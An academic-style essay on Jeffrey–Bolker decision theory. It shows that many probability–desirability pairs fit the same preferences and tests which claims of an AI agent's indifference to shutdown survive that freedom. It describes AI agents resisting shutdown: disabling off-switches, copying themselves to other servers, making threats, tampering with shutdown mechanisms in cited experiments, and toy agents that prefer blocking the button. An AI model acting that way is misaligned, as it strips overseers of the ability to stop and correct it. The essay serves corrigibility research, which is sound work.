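# Non-uniqueness of probability and utility in Jeffrey–Bolker representations and indifference to shutdown

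## Agents that can affect their own shutdown, and preferences between propositions

Decision theory describes an agent by its probabilities, which measure how likely it takes things to be, and its utilities, which measure how good it would find them. Both are usually derived from the agent's preferences. In the theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, many different pairs of probabilities and utilities can fit the same preferences. This matters for a proposal in AI safety to build agents that are indifferent to their own shutdown, because a claim about an agent's indifference might be true under some of these pairs and false under others.

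### The shutdown problem

An AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it can do little for the goal once it has stopped. A simple program cannot act on that reason. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which has no information that it can be switched off and no way to prevent it. Agents that can browse the web, run code and write to people could disable an off-switch, copy themselves to another server, or make promises and threats. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on shutdown evaluations, cites experiments in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

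Thornley states the shutdown problem as the problem of designing agents that meet three conditions:

1. They shut down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. They do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. Otherwise, they pursue goals competently.

Without the third condition the problem would be easy, because an agent too weak to interfere with its shutdown button would not threaten the other two. The condition that the agent must not cause the button to be pressed is more contentious. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops it because people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe. When Thornley describes such an agent as having wants and beliefs, he means only that it acts as if it had them, much as MuZero acts as if it wanted checkmate.

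Indifference was introduced to meet the second condition. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered an agent with one utility function for its ordinary work and another, which rewards shutting down, for after its shutdown button is pressed. Multiplying either function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, changes none of the preferences that function encodes on its own. But once a designer combines the two, the agent's preferences about the button depend on how much utility a completed shutdown earns. If it earns too little, the agent will sacrifice some of its work to make a press less likely. If it earns too much, the agent will do the same to make a press more likely, perhaps by behaving so badly that its programmers want to shut it down. Soares and colleagues proved a version of both claims and concluded that the agent may need to be indifferent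 to whether the button is pressed. They then examined a design that maintains indifference by compensating the agent for the utility it loses, but found that it failed some of their other requirements.

In Thornley's definition, an agent is indifferent between two options when it finds each at least as good as the other. An agent might also lack a preference because it has a preferential gap, where it finds neither option at least as good as the other. The definition does not specify what the options are. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent can rank "the agent shuts down" at all, or can rank only the things it might do.

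### Savage's states, acts and outcomes

Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, the best known in economics, distinguishes states, outcomes and acts. States are features of the world that the agent does not control and may be uncertain about. Outcomes are the good and bad things that may happen. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. For example, going out without an umbrella yields a wet walk if it rains and a pleasant one if it doesn't. The agent ranks acts by expected utility, which is the sum over all states of the state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state.

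Only acts are objects of preference, although an act that yields the same outcome in every state can stand in for that outcome. Savage proved that if a rich enough ranking of acts obeys his axioms, exactly one probability function fits it, together with a utility function that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. The probability function is unique because of preferences between bets. If an agent would rather have a prize depend on heads than have the same prize depend on tails, it presumably considers heads more likely. Preferences between enough bets of this sort, on finely enough divided events, determine every probability.

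The method requires that the choice of act not affect how likely the states are. Titelbaum, in the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, repeats the story of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His reasoning is wrong because studying changes his chance of passing. Savage knew about such cases and ruled them out by requiring that states be independent of acts.

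A shutdown button breaks this requirement in the same way as the exam does. Suppose an agent assigns utility 10 to running and 0 to shutdown, and trying to block the button lowers its utility by 1 whatever happens. Take "someone presses" and "nobody presses" as the states. If someone presses, leaving the button alone yields 0 and blocking yields −1; if nobody presses, leaving it alone yields 10 and blocking yields 9. Leaving it alone is better by 1 in both states, so Savage's formula ranks it higher no matter how likely a press is. But blocking is meant to make a press less likely. If the agent expects a press with probability 0.5 when it leaves the button alone and 0.1 when it blocks, its expected utility is 5 from leaving it alone and 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 9 = 8 from blocking. A modeller who applied Savage's formula to these states would therefore wrongly predict that the agent leaves the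 button alone.

Research on the shutdown problem builds this dependence in from the start. Soares and colleagues write the probability of a press as a quantity that varies with the agent's first action. Thornley's agent chooses between leaving the button alone, trying to prevent a press and trying to cause one, and the three acts differ precisely in the chance of a press that goes with them. (Thornley also speaks of "states", but means situations of the environment at a time, not Savage's states.)

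Savage's defender can redefine the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry discusses a smoker deciding whether to quit. Smoking affects length of life, so the modeller instead uses the smoker's bodily propensity to react to smoking as the state. For the button, the new states might be "the operators will press, and a block would hold", "the operators will press, and a block would fail" and "the operators will not press". The agent's present actions may then have no effect on which of these is true.

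This move is reasonable, but it causes problems if the aim is to learn what the agent believes. To pick the right states, a modeller must already know which features of the world the agent believes are independent of its acts. The lecture notes *Causal Decision Theory* point out that Savage's framework has no good way to represent this independence, at least as a matter of probability; Savage assigns probabilities to states, not to acts. His theorem also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. One of these "acts" would yield the outcome "the agent keeps running because nobody pressed the button" in a state where the operators do press it. It is hard to see what a preference about such an act could be, or how anyone would test for it.

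### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey's theory does away with the three categories. The agent ranks propositions, which are things that can be true or false, such as "it rains", "the agent blocks the button" and "the agent shuts down". The propositions form an algebra, meaning that if X and Y belong to it, so do "X or Y", "X and Y" and "not X". Acts are the propositions that the agent can choose to make true. The agent can therefore rank shutdown directly, and it doesn't have to rank impossible combinations, because the ranking covers only propositions to which it gives nonzero probability. London and Mohseni (2025) adopted this framework in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, partly because it allows an agent to have probabilities for its own acts.

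The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object to an agent assigning probabilities to its own actions, because an agent freely deciding whether to do something shouldn't consult its own forecast of what it will do. This objection has some force for an agent in the middle of a decision, but less for an outsider describing a system that may well have expectations about its own conduct.

The value of a proposition X in this theory is its desirability, V(X), which measures how good it would be, by the agent's lights, to learn that X is true. Hence the other name for it, news value. Most news leaves details open, and Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, describes Jeffrey's way of dealing with this: the desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For two propositions X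 and Y that cannot both be true, and with P for probability,

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

So "X or Y" can never be better news than both X and Y, or worse news than both.

Suppose an agent is partway through a job and can either leave its shutdown button alone or try to block it. If it leaves the button alone and shuts down, it hands the work over cleanly to another system. If it leaves the button alone and keeps running, it must keep pausing in case someone presses the button, and the job stalls. If it tries to block the button and shuts down anyway, the work is lost. If it tries to block the button and keeps running, it finishes the job late. The agent cares only about which of these four outcomes occurs.

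| What happens | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone and shuts down | 0.3 | 2 |
| Leaves the button alone and keeps running | 0.1 | −4 |
| Tries to block the button and shuts down | 0.2 | −3 |
| Tries to block the button and keeps running | 0.4 | 1 |

The proposition that the agent leaves the button alone covers the first two rows. Its desirability is (0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4)) / 0.4 = 0.5. The desirability of trying to block is (0.2 × (−3) + 0.4 × 1) / 0.6, or about −0.33, so the agent would rather learn that it leaves the button alone. The equation also applies to propositions the agent does not choose. Shutdown covers the first and third rows, and its desirability is (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3)) / 0.5 = 0. The desirability of continued running is (0.1 × (−4) + 0.4 × 1) / 0.5, which is also 0.

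A proposition with desirability 0 is, by convention, neutral news. Adding the same number to every desirability would change no preference, so the zero can be put anywhere. The convention is to give desirability 0 to the certain truth, a proposition such as "the agent shuts down or it doesn't", which tells the agent nothing new. Good news then has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability. The table follows this convention, since its four desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities, sum to 0.

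In this table, the probability of shutdown depends on the act. It is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0.2/0.6, about 0.33, if it tries to block it. The averaging equation still applies without redrawing the states. Each act's desirability already reflects these probabilities because it is an average over only the rows in which the agent performs that act.

Whether an agent should choose the act with the highest news value is a separate question. According to evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey defended, it should, so everything an act indicates counts, including things the act does nothing to bring about. Causal decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents it, returns to something like Savage's formula, weighting outcomes by the probabilities of states that the act cannot influence.

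Jeffrey's theory lacks the uniqueness of Savage's. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences obeying suitable axioms always have a representation, a pair of functions P and V that reproduces them, but in general they have many. Two of these pairs can even differ on which of two propositions is more probable. So the probabilities in the table may be only one of several sets that fit the agent's preferences, each with matching desirabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey, since they tend to distrust talk of beliefs that preferences don't determine. The non-uniqueness is also a concern for anyone who wants to know whether an AI system expects its act to change its chance of shutdown, because the system's preferences may not determine the answer.

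### Statements that depend on the scale

Temperature scales are also non-unique, and physicists use them without difficulty. Non-uniqueness is a problem only when someone infers a fact about the world from a feature of the scale. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things, has a test for such inferences. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, held that a statement involving measured quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under the permissible changes of scale.

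If it is 20 degrees Celsius indoors and 10 outdoors, "it is twice as hot inside" is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 68 and 50 and the ratio is 1.36. The statement fails the test because nothing about the air makes either scale the right one. "It is hotter inside" passes, and so do comparisons of differences. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 20 to 25, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees.

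Mohs's scale of mineral hardness supports still fewer statements. It gives talc a 1 and topaz an 8, but these numbers represent only which mineral scratches which, so any others in the same order would do as well. If we multiply every score by 5 and add 17, talc has 22 and topaz 57. Topaz still scores higher than talc, but no longer eight times as high, so the scale does not support saying that topaz is eight times as hard. Comparisons of differences, which were meaningful for temperature, are not meaningful here, because a change that preserves the order can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another.

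A statement can pass the test and still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from the mathematician Fred Roberts, who claims to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo. The claim is meaningful because it is false in kilograms, pounds and every other unit of weight.

A statement is definite if it has the same truth value in every representation of the same preferences. Suppes classed probability as absolutely unique, meaning that no changes to it are permissible. That suits Savage's theory, where a statement such as "the agent thinks a press more likely than not" is automatically definite. In Jeffrey's theory, the permissible changes alter probabilities and desirabilities together, so statements about either need checking. If preferences are the only facts a representation has to reproduce, every pair of probabilities and desirabilities that fits them is equally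 acceptable. If the agent's own judgements of what is more likely count as further facts, some pairs are ruled out, and more statements may become definite.

The agent in the table looks indifferent to shutdown, since it assigns desirability 0 to both shutdown and continued running. But if it leaves the button alone, it prefers shutdown (2) to running (−4), and if it tries to block the button, it prefers running (1) to shutdown (−3). It also considers shutdown more than twice as likely if it leaves the button alone as if it tries to block it. Calling an agent indifferent to shutdown could mean that it ranks shutdown and continued running equally, that it would rank them equally whichever act it chose, or that it sees no benefit in changing the probability of shutdown. On each reading, does the claim hold in every representation of the agent's preferences, as "it is hotter inside" holds on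 every temperature scale, or does it depend on the representation, as "it is twice as hot" depends on the scale?

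## How to find every probability and desirability pair that fits the same preferences

Bolker's uniqueness theorem lets us find every representation of an agent's preferences, so we can check whether a statement holds in all of them. Given any one pair of probabilities and desirabilities that fits the preferences, a formula with one adjustable number yields all the others. Bolker proved the theorem in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and restated it for Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

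Consider an agent that will either start a project or idle, and will either shut down or keep running. It would most like to start the project and keep running, and would least like to start it and then shut down. If it idles, it doesn't care whether it shuts down. The following numbers fit these preferences.

| What happens | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the project and shuts down | 0.25 | −1 |
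| Starts the project and keeps running | 0.25 | 1 |
| Idles and shuts down | 0.25 | 0 |
| Idles and keeps running | 0.25 | 0 |

Let S be the proposition that the agent shuts down. S is true in the first and third rows, so its desirability is (0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0) / 0.5 = −0.5. The desirability of continued running is 0.5. Starting the project and idling both have desirability 0, so the agent is indifferent between its two acts, though it would rather learn that it keeps running than that it shuts down.

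### Bolker's axioms

The axioms state conditions on the agent's ranking without using numbers. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ~ Y means that it is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y means that it either prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them.

The ranking covers an algebra of propositions, which Bolker requires to be complete and atomless. Complete means that joining any collection of incompatible propositions with "or", even infinitely many, gives another proposition in the algebra. Atomless means that for every proposition X other than the contradiction, there is another proposition Y, also not the contradiction, that implies X and differs from it. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might or might not get cramp,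 and a swimmer with cramp might or might not drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. In an atomless algebra such subdivision never ends, so no proposition is an outcome in Savage's sense.

Each of the four rows of the table can therefore be divided into smaller propositions. For example, "The agent idles and shuts down" divides into the case where it rains that day and the case where it doesn't, and each of these divides further. If the agent doesn't care about these details, every part of a row has the same desirability as the row, and the table is still enough to work out the desirability of any proposition.

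**Complete ordering.** For any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, and if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. This ranks all the propositions from worst to best, which is necessary for a single number to give each one's place. It also rules out preferential gaps, though many philosophers doubt that rationality forbids them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the agent could fill the gaps without violating the other axioms. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, defends the ban on smallest propositions in the same way. He notes that complete ordering and this ban are the only structural axioms in Bolker's theorem that a ranking could violate and still have a representation. The defence is less helpful for an agent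 deliberately built to have preferential gaps, since filling them would make it a different agent.

**Averaging.** If X and Y are incompatible, then

- X ≻ Y implies X ≻ (X or Y) ≻ Y, and
- X ~ Y implies X ~ (X or Y) ~ Y.

This condition already follows from Jeffrey's averaging equation, but here it is an axiom about the ranking itself. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) treats it as the basic principle behind such equations. It resembles the heavily criticized independence axiom of other theories, but independence is much stronger because it covers mixtures of X and Y in any proportions a theorist chooses. In "X or Y", the two propositions keep the probabilities the agent already gives them.

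The averaging axiom requires every proposition in the ranking to have positive probability, which excludes the contradiction. If the agent preferred X to Y and gave Y probability zero, then learning "X or Y" would be as good as learning X, which the axiom forbids. Bolker dealt with this by leaving out whatever the agent considers impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* reports that he thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events they feel cannot occur.

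The **Impartiality** axiom lets us derive probabilities from preferences. Suppose the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and we want to know whether it also considers them equally likely. Take a third proposition Z, incompatible with both, that the agent prefers to them. The likelier X is, the less desirable "X or Z" is, and the same goes for Y, so the agent will be indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z" only if X and Y are equally likely. For example, suppose X and Y have desirability 0, and Z has desirability 1 and probability 0.25. If X has probability 0.25 and Y has probability 0.1, then "X or Z" has desirability 0.5, while "Y or Z" has desirability 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71.

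The axiom requires this test to have the same result whichever third proposition we use. Let X, Y and Z be mutually incompatible. If X ~ Y but not X ~ Z, and (X or Z) ~ (Y or Z), then (X or Z′) ~ (Y or Z′) for every Z′ incompatible with X and Y. The two idle rows in the example pass, since each gives 0.5 when joined to "starts the project and keeps running" and −0.5 when joined to "starts the project and shuts down".

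Broome finds the axiom unsatisfactory in one respect, because the only way to explain why anyone should accept it is to say that desirabilities are probability-weighted averages, which is what the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's theory has the same problem, since one of its postulates tests for equal probability by swapping prizes between two events, and the justification for that postulate also assumes expected utility.

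**Continuity** applies to sequences of propositions X₁, X₂, X₃, … in which each proposition implies the next. The limit X of such a sequence is the proposition that at least one of them is true. If A ≻ X ≻ B, then A ≻ Xₙ ≻ B must hold from some n onwards. The same must hold when each proposition is instead implied by the next and X is the proposition that all of them are true. This condition prevents the ranking from jumping at the limit and ensures that the probabilities of infinitely many separate parts add up to the probability of the whole.

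If a ranking obeys all these axioms, Bolker's existence theorem guarantees that some probability function P and desirability function V represent it. The proof constructs P and a function Q, where Q(X) is the probability of X times its desirability, and then obtains V by dividing Q by P. Both P and Q are additive, which means that for incompatible propositions, the value for "X or Y" is the sum of the values for X and Y. For Q, this is the averaging equation with its denominator multiplied out. Q can be negative. Broome describes it as a convenient construction, and it makes the uniqueness theorem much easier to state.

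### The uniqueness theorem

Let P and Q represent the agent's preferences, and let T be the certain truth. In the general form that Broome gives, another pair P′ and Q′ represents the same preferences if and only if there are four numbers a, b, c and d such that

Q′(X) = aQ(X) + bP(X)

P′(X) = cQ(X) + dP(X)

with

- ad − bc > 0,
- cQ(T) + d = 1, and
- cQ(X) + dP(X) > 0 for every X in the ranking.

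The condition on ad − bc stops the new pair from turning the ranking upside down. The equation for T gives the certain truth a probability of 1, and the remaining inequality keeps every probability positive. Dividing Q′ by P′ gives the new desirability,

V′(X) = [aV(X) + b] / [cV(X) + d].

A function of this shape is a fractional linear transformation. If c is 0, d must be 1, so the probabilities don't change and V′ is aV + b. Every theory of expected utility allows this change of zero and unit. The freedom peculiar to Jeffrey's theory comes from nonzero values of c, which make the new probabilities depend on the old desirabilities as well as the old probabilities.

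We can remove the uninteresting part of this freedom by choosing a zero and a unit. If the certain truth has desirability 0 in both representations, then Q(T) = 0, so d = 1, and V′(T) = b, so b = 0. That leaves

P′(X) = P(X)(1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = aV(X)/(1 + cV(X)),

where a is any positive number and sets the unit. Broome stops here. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, sets a equal to 1 + c, so that only one number is left to vary:

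P_c(X) = P(X)(1 + cV(X))

V_c(X) = V(X)(1 + c)/(1 + cV(X))

With this choice, a proposition whose desirability is 1 keeps it, since (1 + c)/(1 + c) = 1. So the zero and unit stay fixed, and c identifies the representation. The convention assumes that some proposition has desirability 1. If the agent's best proposition had a desirability of only 0.5, c could be −1.5 without making any probability negative, but 1 + c would be −0.5 and the formula would reverse the ranking. Choosing a different unit before applying the formula avoids this.

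To show that there are no representations outside this family, we start with the impartiality test. The test uses only preferences, so if two equally ranked propositions are equally probable in one representation, they are equally probable in all of them. A change of representation must therefore multiply the probabilities of all propositions at the same level of the ranking by the same factor r(v), where v is their desirability in the starting representation.

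Now take two incompatible propositions that are equally probable and have desirabilities v and w. Their disjunction has twice the probability of either and desirability (v + w)/2. The new probabilities must also add up, so r((v + w)/2) must be the average of r(v) and r(w). The same reasoning works for unequal probabilities, with a weighted average. Only a straight line satisfies this condition, so r(v) = cv + d. Applying the argument to Q′/P gives av + b, and dividing this by cv + d gives the general formula.

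### Why the order survives, and how far c can go

It remains to check that every pair in Joyce's form really does represent the same preferences.

First, P_c has to be a probability function. It is additive because P_c(X) = P(X) + cQ(X), and P and Q are both additive. The certain truth T still has probability 1 because Q(T) = 0. The new probabilities are positive as long as 1 + cV(X) is positive.

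The averaging equation must also hold for the new pair. When we multiply P_c(X) by V_c(X), the factor 1 + cV(X) cancels and leaves (1 + c)P(X)V(X), which is the old product of probability and desirability times a constant. The new product is therefore additive, and V_c("X or Y") is the average of V_c(X) and V_c(Y), weighted by the new probabilities.

Finally, suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and write x and y for their old desirabilities, so that x > y. The difference between the new ones is

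V_c(X) − V_c(Y) = (1 + c)[x(1 + cy) − y(1 + cx)] / [(1 + cx)(1 + cy)] = (1 + c)(x − y) / [(1 + cx)(1 + cy)].

The terms in cxy cancel in the numerator. The remaining factors are all positive, so X still has the higher desirability. If x = y, the difference is 0 and the two remain equally desirable.

Everything depends on 1 + cV(X) being positive, and this fixes the range of c. Let M be the highest desirability and m the lowest. Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, M is positive and m is negative, because the certain truth is an average of good and bad news and has desirability 0. If c is positive, 1 + cV is smallest for the worst proposition, so we need 1 + cm > 0, which means c < −1/m. If c is negative, it is smallest for the best proposition, so we need 1 + cM > 0, which means c > −1/M. Together,

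−1/M < c < −1/m.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normative theories of rational choice gives the same range. If desirabilities approach M or m without reaching it, Broome's condition allows c to equal the corresponding endpoint, while Joyce excludes it by requiring 1 + cV to stay above some fixed positive number. In the project example, two rows of the table reach the limits of 1 and −1, so c lies strictly between −1 and 1 under both conditions. For the agent that could leave its shutdown button alone or try to block it, desirabilities ran from −4 to 2, so c lies between −0.5 and 0.25.

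The range narrows to the single value 0 only if desirabilities are unbounded above and below. Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons not to have preferences that produce unbounded desirabilities, and so expects non-uniqueness to be the norm.

### Three representations of one agent

For the agent with the project, setting c = 0.5 changes the probability of starting the project and shutting down to 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 × (−1)) = 0.125, and its desirability to −1 × 1.5/0.5 = −3. The other entries follow in the same way.

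| What happens | P, c = 0 | V, c = 0 | P, c = 0.5 | V, c = 0.5 | P, c = −0.5 | V, c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the project and shuts down | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −3 | 0.375 | −1/3 |
| Starts the project and keeps running | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Idles and shuts down | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Idles and keeps running | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

In each representation, the probabilities sum to 1 and the probability-weighted desirabilities sum to 0. The weighted sum is 0.125 × (−3) + 0.375 × 1 = 0 at c = 0.5, and 0.375 × (−1/3) + 0.125 × 1 = 0 at c = −0.5. The idle rows never change because their desirability is 0, which makes the factor 1 + c × 0 equal to 1.

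Propositions that cover several rows provide another check because we can calculate their desirability in two ways. At c = 0.5, shutdown has probability 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, and averaging over its two rows gives (0.125 × (−3) + 0.25 × 0) / 0.375 = −1. Joyce's formula, applied to the starting value of −0.5, also gives −0.5 × 1.5/0.75 = −1. At c = −0.5, both methods give −0.2. Continued running has desirability 0.5, 0.6 and 1/3 in the three representations, in the order of the table. In all three, the agent ranks starting the project and continuing to run highest, then continued running, the neutral propositions, shutdown, and finally starting the project and shutting down.

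The representations differ in the beliefs and desires that produce this ranking. At c = 0.5, an interrupted project is unlikely but very bad, three times as far below neutral as a finished one is above it. At c = −0.5, an interrupted project is likely but only mildly bad. Near the upper end of the range, at c = 0.9, an interrupted project has a probability of only 0.025 and a desirability of −19. An observer who knew all of the agent's preferences between propositions could not tell whether the agent considers interruption likely and mildly bad or unlikely and very bad.

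Whether one proposition is more probable than another can depend on c. Shutdown is as probable as continued running at c = 0, but its probability is 0.375 at c = 0.5 and 0.625 at c = −0.5. Comparisons of differences in desirability can also change with c, whereas comparisons of temperature differences are the same on every temperature scale. At c = 0, the step from the interrupted project up to idling is as large as the step from idling up to the completed project, but at c = 0.5 it is three times as large. The impartiality test, however, compares only propositions that the agent ranks equally. Changing c multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities never change.

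The value c = 0 is not special either. If we start from the middle pair of columns, the desirabilities run from −3 to 1, and c can take any value between −1 and 1/3. Choosing c = −1/3 gives back the left-hand pair, since 0.125 × (1 + (−1/3) × (−3)) = 0.25 and −3 × (2/3)/2 = −1.

Savage would try to separate the three representations by offering the agent bets on its shutdown. Broome reports Bolker's and Jeffrey's explanation of why this doesn't work in their theory. A bet attaches an outcome to an event that may have nothing to do with it, such as fine weather tomorrow to a coin landing heads, so the agent has to imagine a world with different causal connections. Jeffrey's agent keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what. If it thinks someone might really offer it a prize for shutting down, that offer is another proposition in the algebra, and its probability and desirability change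 with c like all the others. A very good or very bad prize could narrow the range of c by extending the range of desirabilities, but as long as the desirabilities have limits, more than one representation remains.

The theorem also leaves open whether the agent actually has any of these probabilities as its degrees of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, several philosophers object that an agent can be represented as having certain degrees of belief without really having them. This objection also applies to Savage's theory, but that theory gives a single candidate probability function.

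### Probability and desirability as directions on a graph

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov observed that different mixtures of probability and utility can express the same preferences. Scott Garrabrant later illustrated this with a picture, which makes the algebra above easier to see.

We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a graph, with its probability, P, as the horizontal coordinate and Q, its probability times its desirability, as the vertical coordinate. Desirability is then the slope of the arrow, and the agent prefers steeper arrows. When X and Y are incompatible, the arrow for "X or Y" is the sum of the arrows for X and Y, drawn end to end, because P and Q are both additive. The sum points in a direction between the two arrows, so the desirability of "X or Y" lies between those of X and Y, as the averaging axiom requires.

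In the project example, the interrupted project is the arrow (0.25, −0.25), the completed project is (0.25, 0.25), and the two idle rows are each (0.25, 0). The four add up to (1, 0), the arrow for the certain truth.

A change of representation applies a linear transformation to the plane of arrows without mirroring it. In Joyce's form, each arrowhead slides sideways by c times its height, and all heights are then multiplied by 1 + c. The arrow for the certain truth lies on the horizontal axis, so it doesn't move. Arrows above and below the axis slide in opposite directions, but their order of steepness stays the same as long as they all point to the right. If c reached 1, the arrow for the interrupted project would point straight down, giving it zero probability and an infinite slope, so c must stay below 1.

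We can get the same effect by rotating the arrows, which is called Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. Suppose a traveller can take a left path or a right path and doesn't know which of two worlds is actual. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and generous city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a nasty swamp. The traveller considers the two worlds equally likely and is also unsure which path they will take, so each of the four combinations of world and path has probability 0.25. If we rotate every arrow 30 degrees anticlockwise and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1 again, we get the following.

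| What happens | P before | V before | P after | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path in Left World (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path in Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path in Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The rotation tips the steep arrows towards the vertical, so good outcomes become less probable and more desirable. The left path is preferred in both representations. Its desirability is 0.25 before the rotation and about 0.97 after it, compared with −0.25 and about 0.29 for the right path. But before the rotation, the traveller's choice is probabilistically independent of which world is actual. Afterwards, the probability of Left World is about 0.25 if the traveller goes left and 0.69 if the traveller goes right, so taking the left path is evidence of being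 in Right World.

The rotation also moves the desirability of the certain truth from 0 to about 0.58. Subtracting this number from every desirability gives a representation in Joyce's family, with c at about −0.58 and a different unit. Because the traveller's desirabilities run from −1 to 1, c has to stay above −1. On the graph, this means the rotation has to stay below 45 degrees, where the arrow for the city would point straight up.

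The impartiality axiom makes a two-dimensional picture sufficient. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker explains that without this axiom, a ranking that satisfies averaging and continuity still has a function J(x, X) that is additive over incompatible propositions, increases with the number x, and equals zero when x is the desirability of X. Impartiality holds exactly when this function can take the form xP(X) − Q(X), so that two additive functions, P and Q, determine the whole ranking. Without impartiality, there might be no fixed pair of functions that represents the ranking, and two dimensions might not be enough. Bolker asks whether there is an interesting decision theory in three dimensions.

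Bolker also treats uniqueness geometrically, by considering all the combinations of P and Q that are positive for every proposition. In the project example, P + cQ is positive whenever c lies between −1 and 1, so each of these combinations is a candidate for the probability. If P and its multiples were the only positive combinations, probability would be unique. In the slides for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, *The Logic of Decision* (1998), he called the unique case "classic" uniqueness and the case with many candidates "weird".

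In the same slides, Bolker compares impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate, the axiom that separates ordinary geometry from its alternatives, and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". The admission is awkward because Jeffrey thought the theory's main advantage was that it did without gambles. Bolker doesn't elaborate in the slides, but he probably means that two equally good and equally probable propositions serve as the two sides of a fair coin. Still, Savage's agent has to rank bets in which a coin controls the weather, while Bolker's axiom uses only propositions that the agent already considers possible, with the probabilities it already gives them.

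## Which statements about indifference to shutdown hold in every representation

A statement about shutdown is definite if its truth value is the same for every allowed c when P_c and V_c replace P and V. We can test statements on two agents from the earlier examples. The project agent, which starts a project or idles, gives shutdown (S) a desirability of −0.5 and continued running (not-S) a desirability of 0.5, and its c can be anything between −1 and 1. The button agent, which leaves its shutdown button alone or tries to block it, gives both S and not-S a desirability of 0, and its c can be anything between −0.5 and 0.25.

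### Ranking shutdown level with continued running

"Indifferent to shutdown" most literally means S ~ not-S, and this is definite. Every representation has to reproduce the same ranking, including ties. Changing c only multiplies the gap between two desirabilities by a positive factor, so a gap of zero stays zero. In this sense, the project agent is definitely not indifferent to shutdown, and the button agent definitely is.

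Indifference in this sense is equivalent to S being neutral, meaning level with the certain truth, T. If S ~ not-S, the averaging axiom implies that "S or not-S", which is T, is level with both. Conversely, suppose S is level with T. If the agent preferred S to not-S, averaging would put T strictly below S, and if it preferred not-S, averaging would put T strictly above S. Either would contradict the assumption, so S and not-S must be level. Joyce defines an agent as caring about X when it is not indifferent between X and not-X. By that definition, the button agent doesn't care whether it shuts down, but it does care how, since it ranks a clean handover far above a shutdown that loses the work.

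The argument assumes that S and not-S both appear in the ranking. If the agent is certain that it will shut down, not-S has probability zero and is excluded. The agent then learns nothing from S, so S ranks equal to T however bad shutdown is. Joyce discusses the same problem for acts. An agent that becomes certain it will perform its favourite act seems to lose its preference for that act, and Jeffrey's answer was to distinguish the agent's desirabilities before it made up its mind from those it has afterwards. A tie between S and T is therefore evidence of indifference to shutdown only if the agent considers continued running possible. Otherwise, an agent resigned to a shutdown it would have tried hard to avoid would look the same as one that doesn't care.

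### Indifference given each act

A stronger condition than an overall tie is that, for every act A, the agent ranks doing A and shutting down level with doing A and continuing to run, or (A and S) ~ (A and not-S). Whether an agent meets this condition is also definite, since the condition only compares places in the ranking. The project agent is definitely indifferent to shutdown if it idles, because both desirabilities are then 0 in every representation. But it prefers to keep running if it starts the project, so "it is indifferent to shutdown whatever it does" is definitely false.

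An agent can be indifferent between shutdown and running overall without being indifferent given each act. The button agent is indifferent overall, but it prefers shutdown if it leaves the button alone and running if it tries to block it.

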